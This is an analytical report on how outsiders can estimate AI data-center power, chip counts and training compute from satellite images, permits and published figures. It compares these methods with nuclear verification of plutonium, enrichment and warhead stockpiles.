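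Epoch AI says product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Epoch AI tuned the model on the reference data, however, so the model may be less accurate at new sites.

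They estimate that, overall, 80 percent of the IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the model gives 100 MW, the true figure should be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. The error can be much larger if the analyst mistakes one kind of cooling for another, as happened at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

Combining several sources makes an estimate more reliable. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports and others from their own models of the cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. Air quality permits are especially useful in the United States because they list each backup generator and its capacity. But operators sometimes install much less backup power than the site uses at its peak, a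 practice increasingly common at the largest AI sites.

### From megawatts to chips

A satellite can't see which chips are in a building. Unless the owner has disclosed them, Epoch AI infers the type from who owns the site and when it opened, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It then calculates:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

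The server overhead accounts for ordinary processors, memory and networking parts in the same servers as the AI chips. The IT overhead, set at 1.14, accounts for the rest of the computing equipment. For one common Nvidia system the two multiply to 1.74, and Epoch AI uses the same figure for servers from other makers. The final step converts the chips to H100 equivalents:

H100e = chip quantity × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

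The divisor is half of Nvidia's advertised peak for the H100 because that peak assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Developers of the most advanced models rarely use this feature in training.

Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and its chips are rated at 1.2 kW each. With an overhead factor of 1.74, each chip accounts for about 2.1 kW, so the building holds about 48,000 chips. If each chip does 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, the building has the computing capacity of about 120,000 H100s (120,000 H100e).

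Data centers that draw the same power can differ widely in computing capacity, depending on their chips. Epoch AI lists 79 MW for each of the first three buildings at Omaha, but it credits the first with 40,000 H100e and the third with 111,000, because it assumes that Google filled the later building with newer chips. It expects a fifth building, in 2028, to reach about 400,000 H100e with the same power. An analyst with only satellite images would have no reason to think that one of these buildings had ten times the computing capacity of another.

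### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Outsiders can learn about American data centers from permits, local newspapers and executives' public statements. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a better test of what they can learn about a country that publishes less. In a study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's capacity, mostly from satellite images.

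The images show that data centers have replaced villages in the campus's three zones. All three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but the roofs in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, and some have no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips and excluded them, which left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. Huawei's documents also mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the view that much of the campus is for AI.

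Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the history building by building. Its power and compute figures are running totals for the buildings Epoch AI judged to be operating.

| Date | What happened | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing began in all three zones | 0 | 0 |
| February 2025 | Building 1 was structurally complete and Building 4 nearly so | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans were turning on Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
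| March 2026 | Vapor rose from Building 1; Building 4 had no vapor and still had a crane | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans were turning on Building 4, with cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans were turning on Building 5, and Building 6 was under construction | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 opens | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 opens | 351 MW | 141,000 |

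The evidence that fans were turning comes from the way many satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart. When software combines the colors, stationary objects line up, but a moving fan blade leaves colored "ghosts". Water vapor is another good sign, because an evaporative cooling tower steams only when it is removing heat. But warm, damp air condenses best in cold weather, so a tower without a plume in August may still be working. The March comparison is more informative because both buildings were in the same weather.

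By August 2026 Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the campus. Most dates in the table are the dates of images, and a building may have started up weeks or months before an image showed its fans moving. For Building 2 the researchers also had a local government announcement that its completion paperwork went through around September 23. They allowed three more months for installing the servers.

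Cottier and Bye's cooling model gives 286 MW of IT power for the four finished buildings, but the table lists only 216 MW when the last of them opens. Epoch AI's directory scales the capacity down because only about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger area are reportedly occupied, and 76 percent of 286 MW is 217 MW. The lower figure therefore depends on a reported average for the whole area, which may not hold for Huawei's buildings.

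Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales over time, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to around 0.76 of an H100, plus 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these come to 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so the compute figure is much less certain than the power figure.

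They checked the result against estimates of Huawei's total sales. Horinger would have used about 11 percent of the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which they found plausible. This check does little more than rule out an absurdly high answer, because they had already used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

Cottier and Bye's main finding was that Horinger has about 7 percent as much AI compute as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, and would have only 13 percent even at the top of its confidence interval. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists that site at 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW. These figures are firmer than those for Horinger because they rest partly on a securities filing by SpaceX. Horinger has 18 percent of the IT power of Colossus 2, and most of the remaining difference in compute comes from Huawei's less efficient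 chips. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. An undiscovered site could still be larger, but their conclusion about Horinger itself seems safe.

### How much can satellite images show?

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking its spread. As the Federation of American Scientists summarizes their case, it is difficult to work out from images how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they consume. In its 2026 report, the federation agrees that satellite images can't show the chips, but argues that they are still valuable for checking construction independently and broadly estimating capacity.

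The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and the Horinger case gives each some support. The images produced a useful estimate of power capacity, but the chip type came from sales data, as Heim and Pilz would have expected. Heim and Pilz were also right to distinguish a site's actual power consumption from its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers it tracks consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Analysts can tell from a turning fan that a building is in use, but they can't measure the fan's speed.

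The federation may be too cautious about detecting activity. Its report suggests that after construction, parked vehicles may be the only visible sign of operation, and they show little except that staff are probably there. The ghosts and vapor at Horinger are better evidence. The federation also found that size estimates based on cooling at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Such estimates would be good enough to tell a huge data center from a medium-sized one, but too rough to enforce a limit of, say, 350 MW.

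The federation notes that before a data center's roof goes on, its foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand. This would give an estimate of capacity that doesn't depend on the cooling, but as at Natanz, someone has to photograph the site before it is covered.

### Thermal, radar and aerial images

Thermal cameras measure heat directly and could help show what is running. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, says one of its pictures of a large American data center shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are active. Payload, a trade publication on the space business, reported a SatVu executive's claim that images with a resolution of 3.5 meters can show a data center turning on its cooling. SatVu is describing its own product, but its claims are plausible because almost all the electricity that enters a data center ends up as heat.

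The images still have to be recent. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a thermal image that SatVu released in December 2025 was probably taken in 2023, before the company's first satellite failed. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026. Thermal images also can't establish whether a building houses AI chips. The one SatVu released shows a cryptocurrency mining center, whose chips are no use for training AI models but heat a building in much the same way.

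Journalists have also used cruder heat data. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found a heat island around a data center in Pando, Uruguay, using 25 years of satellite images. Images over that period can show that the area has warmed since the data center was built, but not which parts of the building were busy on a given day.

Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and time the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They would help track construction in places where clouds often block ordinary satellite cameras. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar and thermal images as subjects for future research on data centers.

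Drones and small aircraft get much closer. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal footage to identify cooling equipment and determine when a site has started up, as it did at Colossus 2. Aerial photography also led to the closest thing so far to enforcement based on a data center's signatures. According to the federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Memphis site, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Anyone could count the turbines from the air, but a private group could not charter a similar flight over Inner Mongolia.

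### Chip factories

The factories that make AI chips are conspicuous too. An advanced factory costs many billions of dollars, takes years to build, and needs a constant supply of power and very pure water. Outsiders can follow its construction and measure its buildings much as they do with data centers.

A chip factory's output is far harder to see than the factory itself. The same production line may make AI chips one month and phone processors the next, and a photograph of the roof doesn't show how many of the chips work. Similarly, the floor area of an enrichment hall limits how many centrifuges will fit but doesn't show how many are spinning. To estimate AI chip output from a factory's size, analysts also need records of equipment purchases, sales figures or information from somebody who works there.

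## Dual-use computing and data centers that are hard to find

A data center, like a chip factory, can change what it produces without looking any different from above. Its owner may use the same chips to train a new model one week and to answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations the next. An outsider who has found the building and estimated its power still can't tell whether the owner is breaking a limit on training. Outsiders may also have failed to find some data centers.

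### Telling permitted use from forbidden use

Almost every weapons technology has some civilian use, so knowing that AI is "dual-use" doesn't help much in judging how hard it would be to monitor. Daley borrows two measures that are more useful from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Verifiers need to see more when distinguishability is low, and a country reveals more by letting them look when integration is high. The same reasoning applies to an AI agreement that separates permitted from forbidden training instead of civilian from military use.

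| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | High | Low | Limits that satellites could check |
| Uranium enrichment | Low from outside, high with samples | Low | Inspections |
| Biotechnology | Low | High in civilian industry | A weapons ban without inspectors |
| AI computing | Low once the building is known | High | No binding limits |

How easy it is to tell military from civilian uses of a technology can change over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked to inspect Soviet space launch sites too, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and pads for both purposes. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were mostly in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries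 agreed on limits.

Biotechnology is still hard to monitor. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets. Daley notes that ordinary political disputes, such as those over export controls, also helped defeat the proposed inspection system.

Vaynman and Volpe found five technologies, including drones and cyber weapons, that were widely integrated and whose military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish. Of these, only biological weapons got a treaty, and it was weak. They expected AI to be just as difficult, but they were thinking mainly of military AI software, and their data left out components such as microprocessors. Daley places AI computing between silos and biotechnology, because a large cluster is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and scarce chips. That seems right for finding the cluster, but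 biotechnology is the closer comparison for determining what happens inside it.

### Why a sample settles the question for uranium

Enrichment is dual-use too. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 for reactor fuel or to about 90 percent for a bomb. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the other atoms raises the share to 4 percent, and removing another 167 or so raises it to roughly 90 percent.

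But the enrichment level is a physical property of the product, so inspectors can measure it from a sample. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow, an Iranian plant with a declared maximum of 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. The measurement gave the two sides a specific figure to discuss, even if they disagreed about the cause.

AI training leaves no residue for inspectors to swab. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a forbidden run gives off the same kind of heat as a permitted one. Inspectors could examine records and rerun declared jobs, but outsiders often don't know who is using a data center. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has computing power equivalent to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but it marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". AI companies also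 rent computing capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for any given site is often secret.

Outside nuclear analysts can't measure enrichment levels either. They have relied on measurements that IAEA inspectors took and the agency published. Outside AI analysts could do the same if an agreement created an inspectorate that published its findings.

Engineers might also be able to make types of AI computing easier to tell apart. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model efficiently across groups. Someone would still have to enter the data center to check the wiring.

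### What Epoch's 46 percent means

A list of data centers may be incomplete. Epoch AI's database included 86 sites in mid-September 2026 and covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*.

The 46 percent figure is the share of compute that Epoch AI has covered, not the chance that outsiders would find any particular data center. Epoch AI mostly starts with the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the missing compute is probably in buildings that nobody is hiding but that the researchers haven't studied yet. But their searches usually start with a tip, so the figure is a poor guide to how often they would find a site whose owner had kept quiet.

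An earlier project had better coverage of the systems that matter most. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The dataset included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's records. The other half were missing even though no agreement gave anyone a reason to hide them.

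The many sites below 100 MW that Epoch AI leaves out could add up to a lot of compute. Epoch AI also can't use its cooling model on some larger buildings, such as Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone are enough to find even the largest data centers, and adds that smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings.

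### How outsiders missed nuclear sites

Nuclear analysts have also had trouble finding hidden sites. Iran began building the Natanz enrichment plant around 2000 or 2001. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the opposition group that later made the false Maritan claim, announced that Iran had a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Intelligence agencies were probably already watching it. That December, Albright's institute published satellite images and identified the site as an enrichment plant. Outside analysts had missed it for a year or two, until a tip led them to it.

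Fordow stayed out of public view for longer. Iran said it began building the plant in 2007, but the IAEA saw signs of construction in satellite images from several years earlier. Western intelligence agencies found it first, and the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA it was building a second enrichment plant. Independent analysts located it in commercial satellite images within days of the announcement.

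Civilian monitors missed the Syrian reactor for its entire existence. According to American intelligence, construction began around 2001. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't work out what it was for, partly because it had no cooling tower. Israel obtained photographs from inside and bombed the building in September 2007. Albright's institute published the building's probable location seven weeks later, and some people continued to dispute that it was a reactor.

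In all three cases, outsiders could find or explain the site quickly, but only after someone had pointed them to roughly the right place. Independent researchers were the first to find China's silo fields, but silos are easy to distinguish and there were hundreds of them. Commercial images are also much better and more frequent than in 2007. Even so, a quiet data center is more like the Syrian reactor than a field of silos.

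### How large a cluster could stay unnoticed?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that data centers nobody is deliberately hiding are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW. Below that size, they look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

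The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program detected every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew only 3.2 MW, so the test shows little about sites between 3 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict the federation's doubts about finding sites from scratch, because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. A high detection rate alone doesn't make the search manageable. Suppose a region has 100,000 large buildings, of which 100 are data centers, and a program recognizes all 100 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Analysts would have to check about 1,100 buildings, roughly 1,000 of which would not be data centers.

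Electricity use wouldn't narrow the list of possible sites very far. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw large amounts of power around the clock.

Chip sales set a rough upper limit on hidden compute. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million AI chips may have no known owner. It seems much more likely that most of these chips belong to many smaller, unidentified buyers, but a hidden cluster as large as the biggest known ones is still possible.

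### Training across several sites

A developer may not need one large building to train a model, though ordinary training requires very fast connections because all the chips combine their results after every step. For a model with 12 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full update is 24 gigabytes. Sending it over a 5-gigabit-per-second link takes about 38 seconds, which is far too slow if each step takes a second or two.

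A family of methods called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine their changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which developers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. They needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training, and the model did as well on standard language tests as one trained in a single data center.

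That model is small by current standards, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research suggesting that these methods work better as models grow. The methods also keep working when sites drop out for a while. Companies already train large models in more than one place. Google DeepMind used several data centers for its first Gemini model, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though it isn't clear how many or how far apart they were.

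The largest training runs would still be visible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run split across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. The sites would average more than 800 MW each, large enough for satellites to photograph easily. Epoch AI also expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they rely on splitting runs across distant sites. Training over the internet with many volunteers or small owners is growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI considers it unlikely to match the leading developers' compute before the end of the decade (*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, 2025).

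Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centers as long as the runs are unrestricted. An agreement could change that, because a government trying to break a ban would have a reason to spread the work out. They think inspectors might then have to monitor even fairly small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

Daley replies that a frontier training run is still a large industrial project wherever it takes place. It needs chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the chips. Splitting a gigawatt among many buildings requires just as many chips, and it adds construction crews, technicians and utility staff who might notice something. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and checks on who holds each chip could still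 work when developers divide training among small clusters. But outsiders can't carry out the chip checks themselves.

### One large campus or fifty small sites

Suppose one country declares a campus with 1 GW of IT power, while another has fifty sites of 20 MW each. If both have as much compute per megawatt as Google's Omaha site, each country has about 840,000 H100e. The table shows how long each would take to complete a forbidden training run at half of peak speed. The lower limit comes from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that use the higher one.

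| Computers used | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The 1 GW campus | 20 minutes | 14 days |
| One 20 MW site | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| Fifty 20 MW sites, with no loss of speed | 20 minutes | 14 days |

Outsiders could easily find the campus, check its declared size, follow new construction and see whether it was operating. But a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take only about 4 percent of its annual capacity. The owner could use the rest to serve customers, and outside observers would not be able to tell whether the run had taken place.

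How much distributed training matters for the fifty small sites depends on the limit. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP it hardly matters, because any one site could break the limit in less than a day. At 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP the country would need many sites to work together. All fifty could finish a training run of that size in four weeks, even if slow connections halved their speed.

If outsiders had a 5 percent chance of finding each of fifty sites, and the chances were independent, they would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. To have an even chance of finding all fifty, they would need an almost 99 percent chance of finding each. Real chances wouldn't be independent, since a builder might use the same inconspicuous design everywhere, and analysts who missed one site would probably miss the others too.

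If the agreement limited only training, finding a single 20 MW data center would prove very little. If it also required owners to register every site of that size, an unregistered one would be a violation whatever its chips were doing, and outsiders could usefully report it without seeing inside. The country could get around this by registering all fifty sites as ordinary cloud data centers, and then only inspectors with access could check what the chips were doing.

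## Estimating training compute and chip stocks, compared with fissile material stockpiles

Outsiders can sometimes calculate how much a facility has produced without seeing inside it. Nuclear analysts have done this for reactors and enrichment plants for decades, and AI analysts now do something similar for training runs. Both groups also estimate how much of something a country or company holds, usually by adding up what it has made or bought and subtracting what it has used or lost.

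### Plutonium from a reactor's heat

Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, expressed the link between a reactor's heat and its plutonium as a formula for a year's output from a reactor like the one at Yongbyon:

Plutonium (kg) = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

P is the thermal power in megawatts, and C is the heat the reactor produced over the year as a share of what it would have produced at full power. The last number is the plutonium yield in kilograms per megawatt-day. For a 25 MW reactor with C at 80 percent, the formula gives 6.6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024) gives a similar ceiling of 6 kg.

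The reactor's plutonium yield per unit of energy varies by only about 10 percent, but its operating history is much less certain. Estimates of its power ranged from 20 to 30 MW, and it worked badly in its first years. If it had averaged 80 percent of full power from 1986 to the spring of 1994, it would have made 53 kg of plutonium, which few people believed.

When North Korea unloaded the reactor in 1994, Albright estimated the plutonium in the fuel from how much heat each ton had probably produced. Low, middle and high assumptions gave 17, 25 and 33 kg. It was less clear whether North Korea had already removed some fuel. It had declared about 100 grams of separated plutonium, all from one round of processing in 1990. IAEA inspectors swabbed the equipment and measured americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. The results indicated separate rounds in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Albright calculated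 that if North Korea had unloaded between half and all of the fuel in 1989, it could have obtained 7 to 14 kg. The public knew the reactor had shut down that year only because the American defense secretary had mentioned it on television. He said the shutdown had lasted 100 days, but another official later said it was closer to 70.

Commercial satellites later gave outsiders some independent evidence. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006* (Albright and Brannan, 2006) draws on images that show a plume over the reactor's cooling tower in January 2005, none in April and June, and one again in September. The missing plume supported reports that North Korea had shut the reactor down, probably to unload it. The paper estimates that the country had produced 43 to 61 kg of plutonium in total and had separated 20 to 53 kg of it, enough for 4 to 13 weapons. The range for separated plutonium is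 wider because outsiders did not know how much of the fuel had gone through the separation plant.

Inspectors have not confirmed North Korea's own figures, so the figures are a weak test of these estimates. Officials told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that they had reported 30 kg of separated plutonium. Hecker (2008) had estimated 40 to 50 kg, at least two bombs' worth more. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security noted that 30 kg was near the low end of its own range. Press accounts of a fuller declaration in 2008 disagree slightly. *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (Kang 2011) cites reports of 37 kg in all and 30.8 kg extracted, while Daily NK's *26kg of plutonium used for product* gives 38.5 and 31 kg.

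The same formula can be used to estimate the reactor's more recent plutonium production. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) reports that the reactor began a new cycle in mid-October 2024 and was discharging hot water in an image from December 5, 2025. Over those 416 days, it would have made 9.4 kg of plutonium if it ran continuously at 25 MW, or 5.2 kg if it ran at 20 MW with a 70 percent capacity factor, as Kang assumed for 2003 to 2007.

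### Separative work

For enriched uranium, analysts estimate how much sorting of isotopes a plant can do. They measure this in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + T·V(x<sub>T</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. To make 1 kg of 90 percent uranium while leaving 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste, a plant needs about 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 SWU. *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996* (Albright, Berkhout and Walker, 1997), the standard public inventory of its time, rounds the SWU figure to 200.

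In 2010 North Korean engineers showed Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. At 200 SWU per kilogram, that capacity could produce 40 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. But if the plant was making reactor fuel, as the North Koreans said, it was producing no weapon-grade uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2012) estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for 6 to 18 weapons, but its estimate for weapon-grade uranium had a lower bound of zero.

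Electricity use can help analysts estimate enrichment at older plants. Gaseous diffusion, the method behind nearly all American, British, French and Chinese bomb uranium up to the 1990s, typically takes 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Albright and colleagues give a range of 50 to 400 for centrifuges, so one centrifuge plant could do eight times as much enrichment as another with the same amount of electricity. Analysts who convert a data center's megawatts into computing power have a similar problem when they don't know which chips are inside.

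### How accurate are the world totals?

The main current inventory is *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. It puts the world total at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 tons of separated plutonium. Most of the uranium is in weapons or available for them, but only about 140 tons of the plutonium is. The rest of the plutonium is either civilian or material that governments have promised not to use in weapons. That distinction can depend on a promise alone, since most of the 49.4 tons of plutonium that the United States has set aside is still in weapon parts.

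Albright and colleagues warned that their error margins mostly indicated how confident they were and weren't calculated statistically. For the world totals at the end of 1994, the uncertainty was about 10 percent for plutonium and 25 percent for highly enriched uranium. It could be much larger for individual countries. Analysts assumed that Soviet reactors had run much like the American ones at Hanford, partly because Soviet engineers had copied American designs. They also estimated Soviet production from krypton-85 in the atmosphere, after subtracting what other sources had released. Highly enriched uranium was still harder to estimate a decade later, when the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2007) could say only that the world had between 1,400 and 2,000 tons of it, mostly because Russia hadn't revealed how much it had made.

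Even an owner with complete access to a stockpile can't determine its exact size. When the US Department of Energy disclosed its plutonium accounts in the 1990s, its records and its physical inventory differed by 2.8 tons, enough for 700 warheads at 4 kg each. Poor measurements in the 1940s and 1950s, along with plutonium that stuck to pipes or went out with the waste, can explain the gap without theft. An outsider's estimate could not have been more accurate than the department's own records.

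### 5,100 warheads and 95 tons of plutonium

Kristensen and Norris estimated that there were 5,100 American warheads, 0.3 percent below the 5,113 that a Pentagon fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), gave for September 30, 2009. Korda recalls that they were about to publish when the official figure came out. Kristensen's post at the time, *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, compared the official figure with an estimate from February 2009 and found a difference of 87 warheads, or 1.7 percent. Either result is excellent, though officials had helped by announcing in 2004 that they would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half" and in 2007 that they would cut a further 15 percent.

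A warhead count starts with the weapons that can carry warheads. Norris and Kristensen (2010), in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*, took 12 submarines with 24 missiles each and assumed an average of four warheads per missile, which gives 1,152. They added 500 warheads on land-based missiles, 316 for bombers and 500 for shorter-range weapons, for a total of 2,468 in service. About 2,600 more were in reserve, which is the hardest part to see from outside. The Pentagon had already published the total when this breakdown appeared, so the match between the two totals doesn't confirm each part.

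A warhead count is also a fairly poor guide to the amount of fissile material. The 5,113 figure left out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, of which Norris and Kristensen thought there were 3,500 to 4,500. *National Nuclear Security Administration Reports Lower Overall Plutonium Inventory in U.S* (Finlayson, 2012) puts US plutonium holdings in September 2009 at 95.4 tons, including 81.3 tons of weapon-grade. Modern warheads contain an average of perhaps 3 to 4 kg, so the whole declared stockpile would account for 15 to 20 tons. Analysts could count every warhead correctly and still miss about three-quarters of the weapon-grade plutonium. Similarly, they can't tell how much compute an AI company has from a list of the models it has released.

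### Two ways to estimate a training run

The closest nuclear counterpart to training compute is separative work, since both measure work done, and chips are more like centrifuges than like plutonium. One way to estimate training compute is from the model itself:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

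The other way starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

This has nearly the same form as Albright's plutonium formula. Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves in useful calculation.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, to apply both formulas. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s and a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. An H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format Meta used is 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so the second formula gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 10 to 25 percent higher than the first. Some of the difference may come from chip-hours used for restarts and other work outside the main run.

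DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is a harder case. DeepSeek made it by further training an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Only those 37 billion count in the formula, so an analyst who used all 671 billion would get an answer 18 times too high.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
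| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimate from the model | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.788 million (H800) |
| Estimate from hardware, at 40 percent of 16-bit peak | 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

The H800 is a Chinese-market version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. The two estimates for V3 differ by about 20 percent.

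DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format, so an analyst has to know which peak speed a utilization figure refers to. DeepSeek's 2025 paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports utilization of about 39 to 44 percent of the 16-bit peak, which fits the 40 percent in the table. An analyst who applied 40 percent to the 8-bit peak would get 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, twice the estimate based on the 16-bit peak.

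The two routes also help check a developer's honesty. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino multiplies DeepSeek's reported chip-hours by 1.5 because Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate them. If the token count is right, the higher figure would put V3's utilization at about 22 percent of the 16-bit peak, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's published 39 to 44 percent. But the utilization and token count are also DeepSeek's own claims. Outsiders can check only the parameter count, using the published model.

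### Closed models and reinforcement learning

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, so analysts mostly estimate training compute from hardware. They look for a cluster the company is known to have used, guess how long the run lasted, and borrow a utilization figure from published runs. Prices and response speeds can give a rough idea of a model's size.

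xAI's first Colossus cluster shows how wide the resulting range can be. Pilz and colleagues put it at 200,000 chips and 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> 16-bit operations per second in March 2025. A 30-day run at 30 percent utilization would come to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a 150-day run at 50 percent would come to 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The high figure is eight times the low one, even though the number of chips is the same. An analyst could not say from this whether such a run had broken a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

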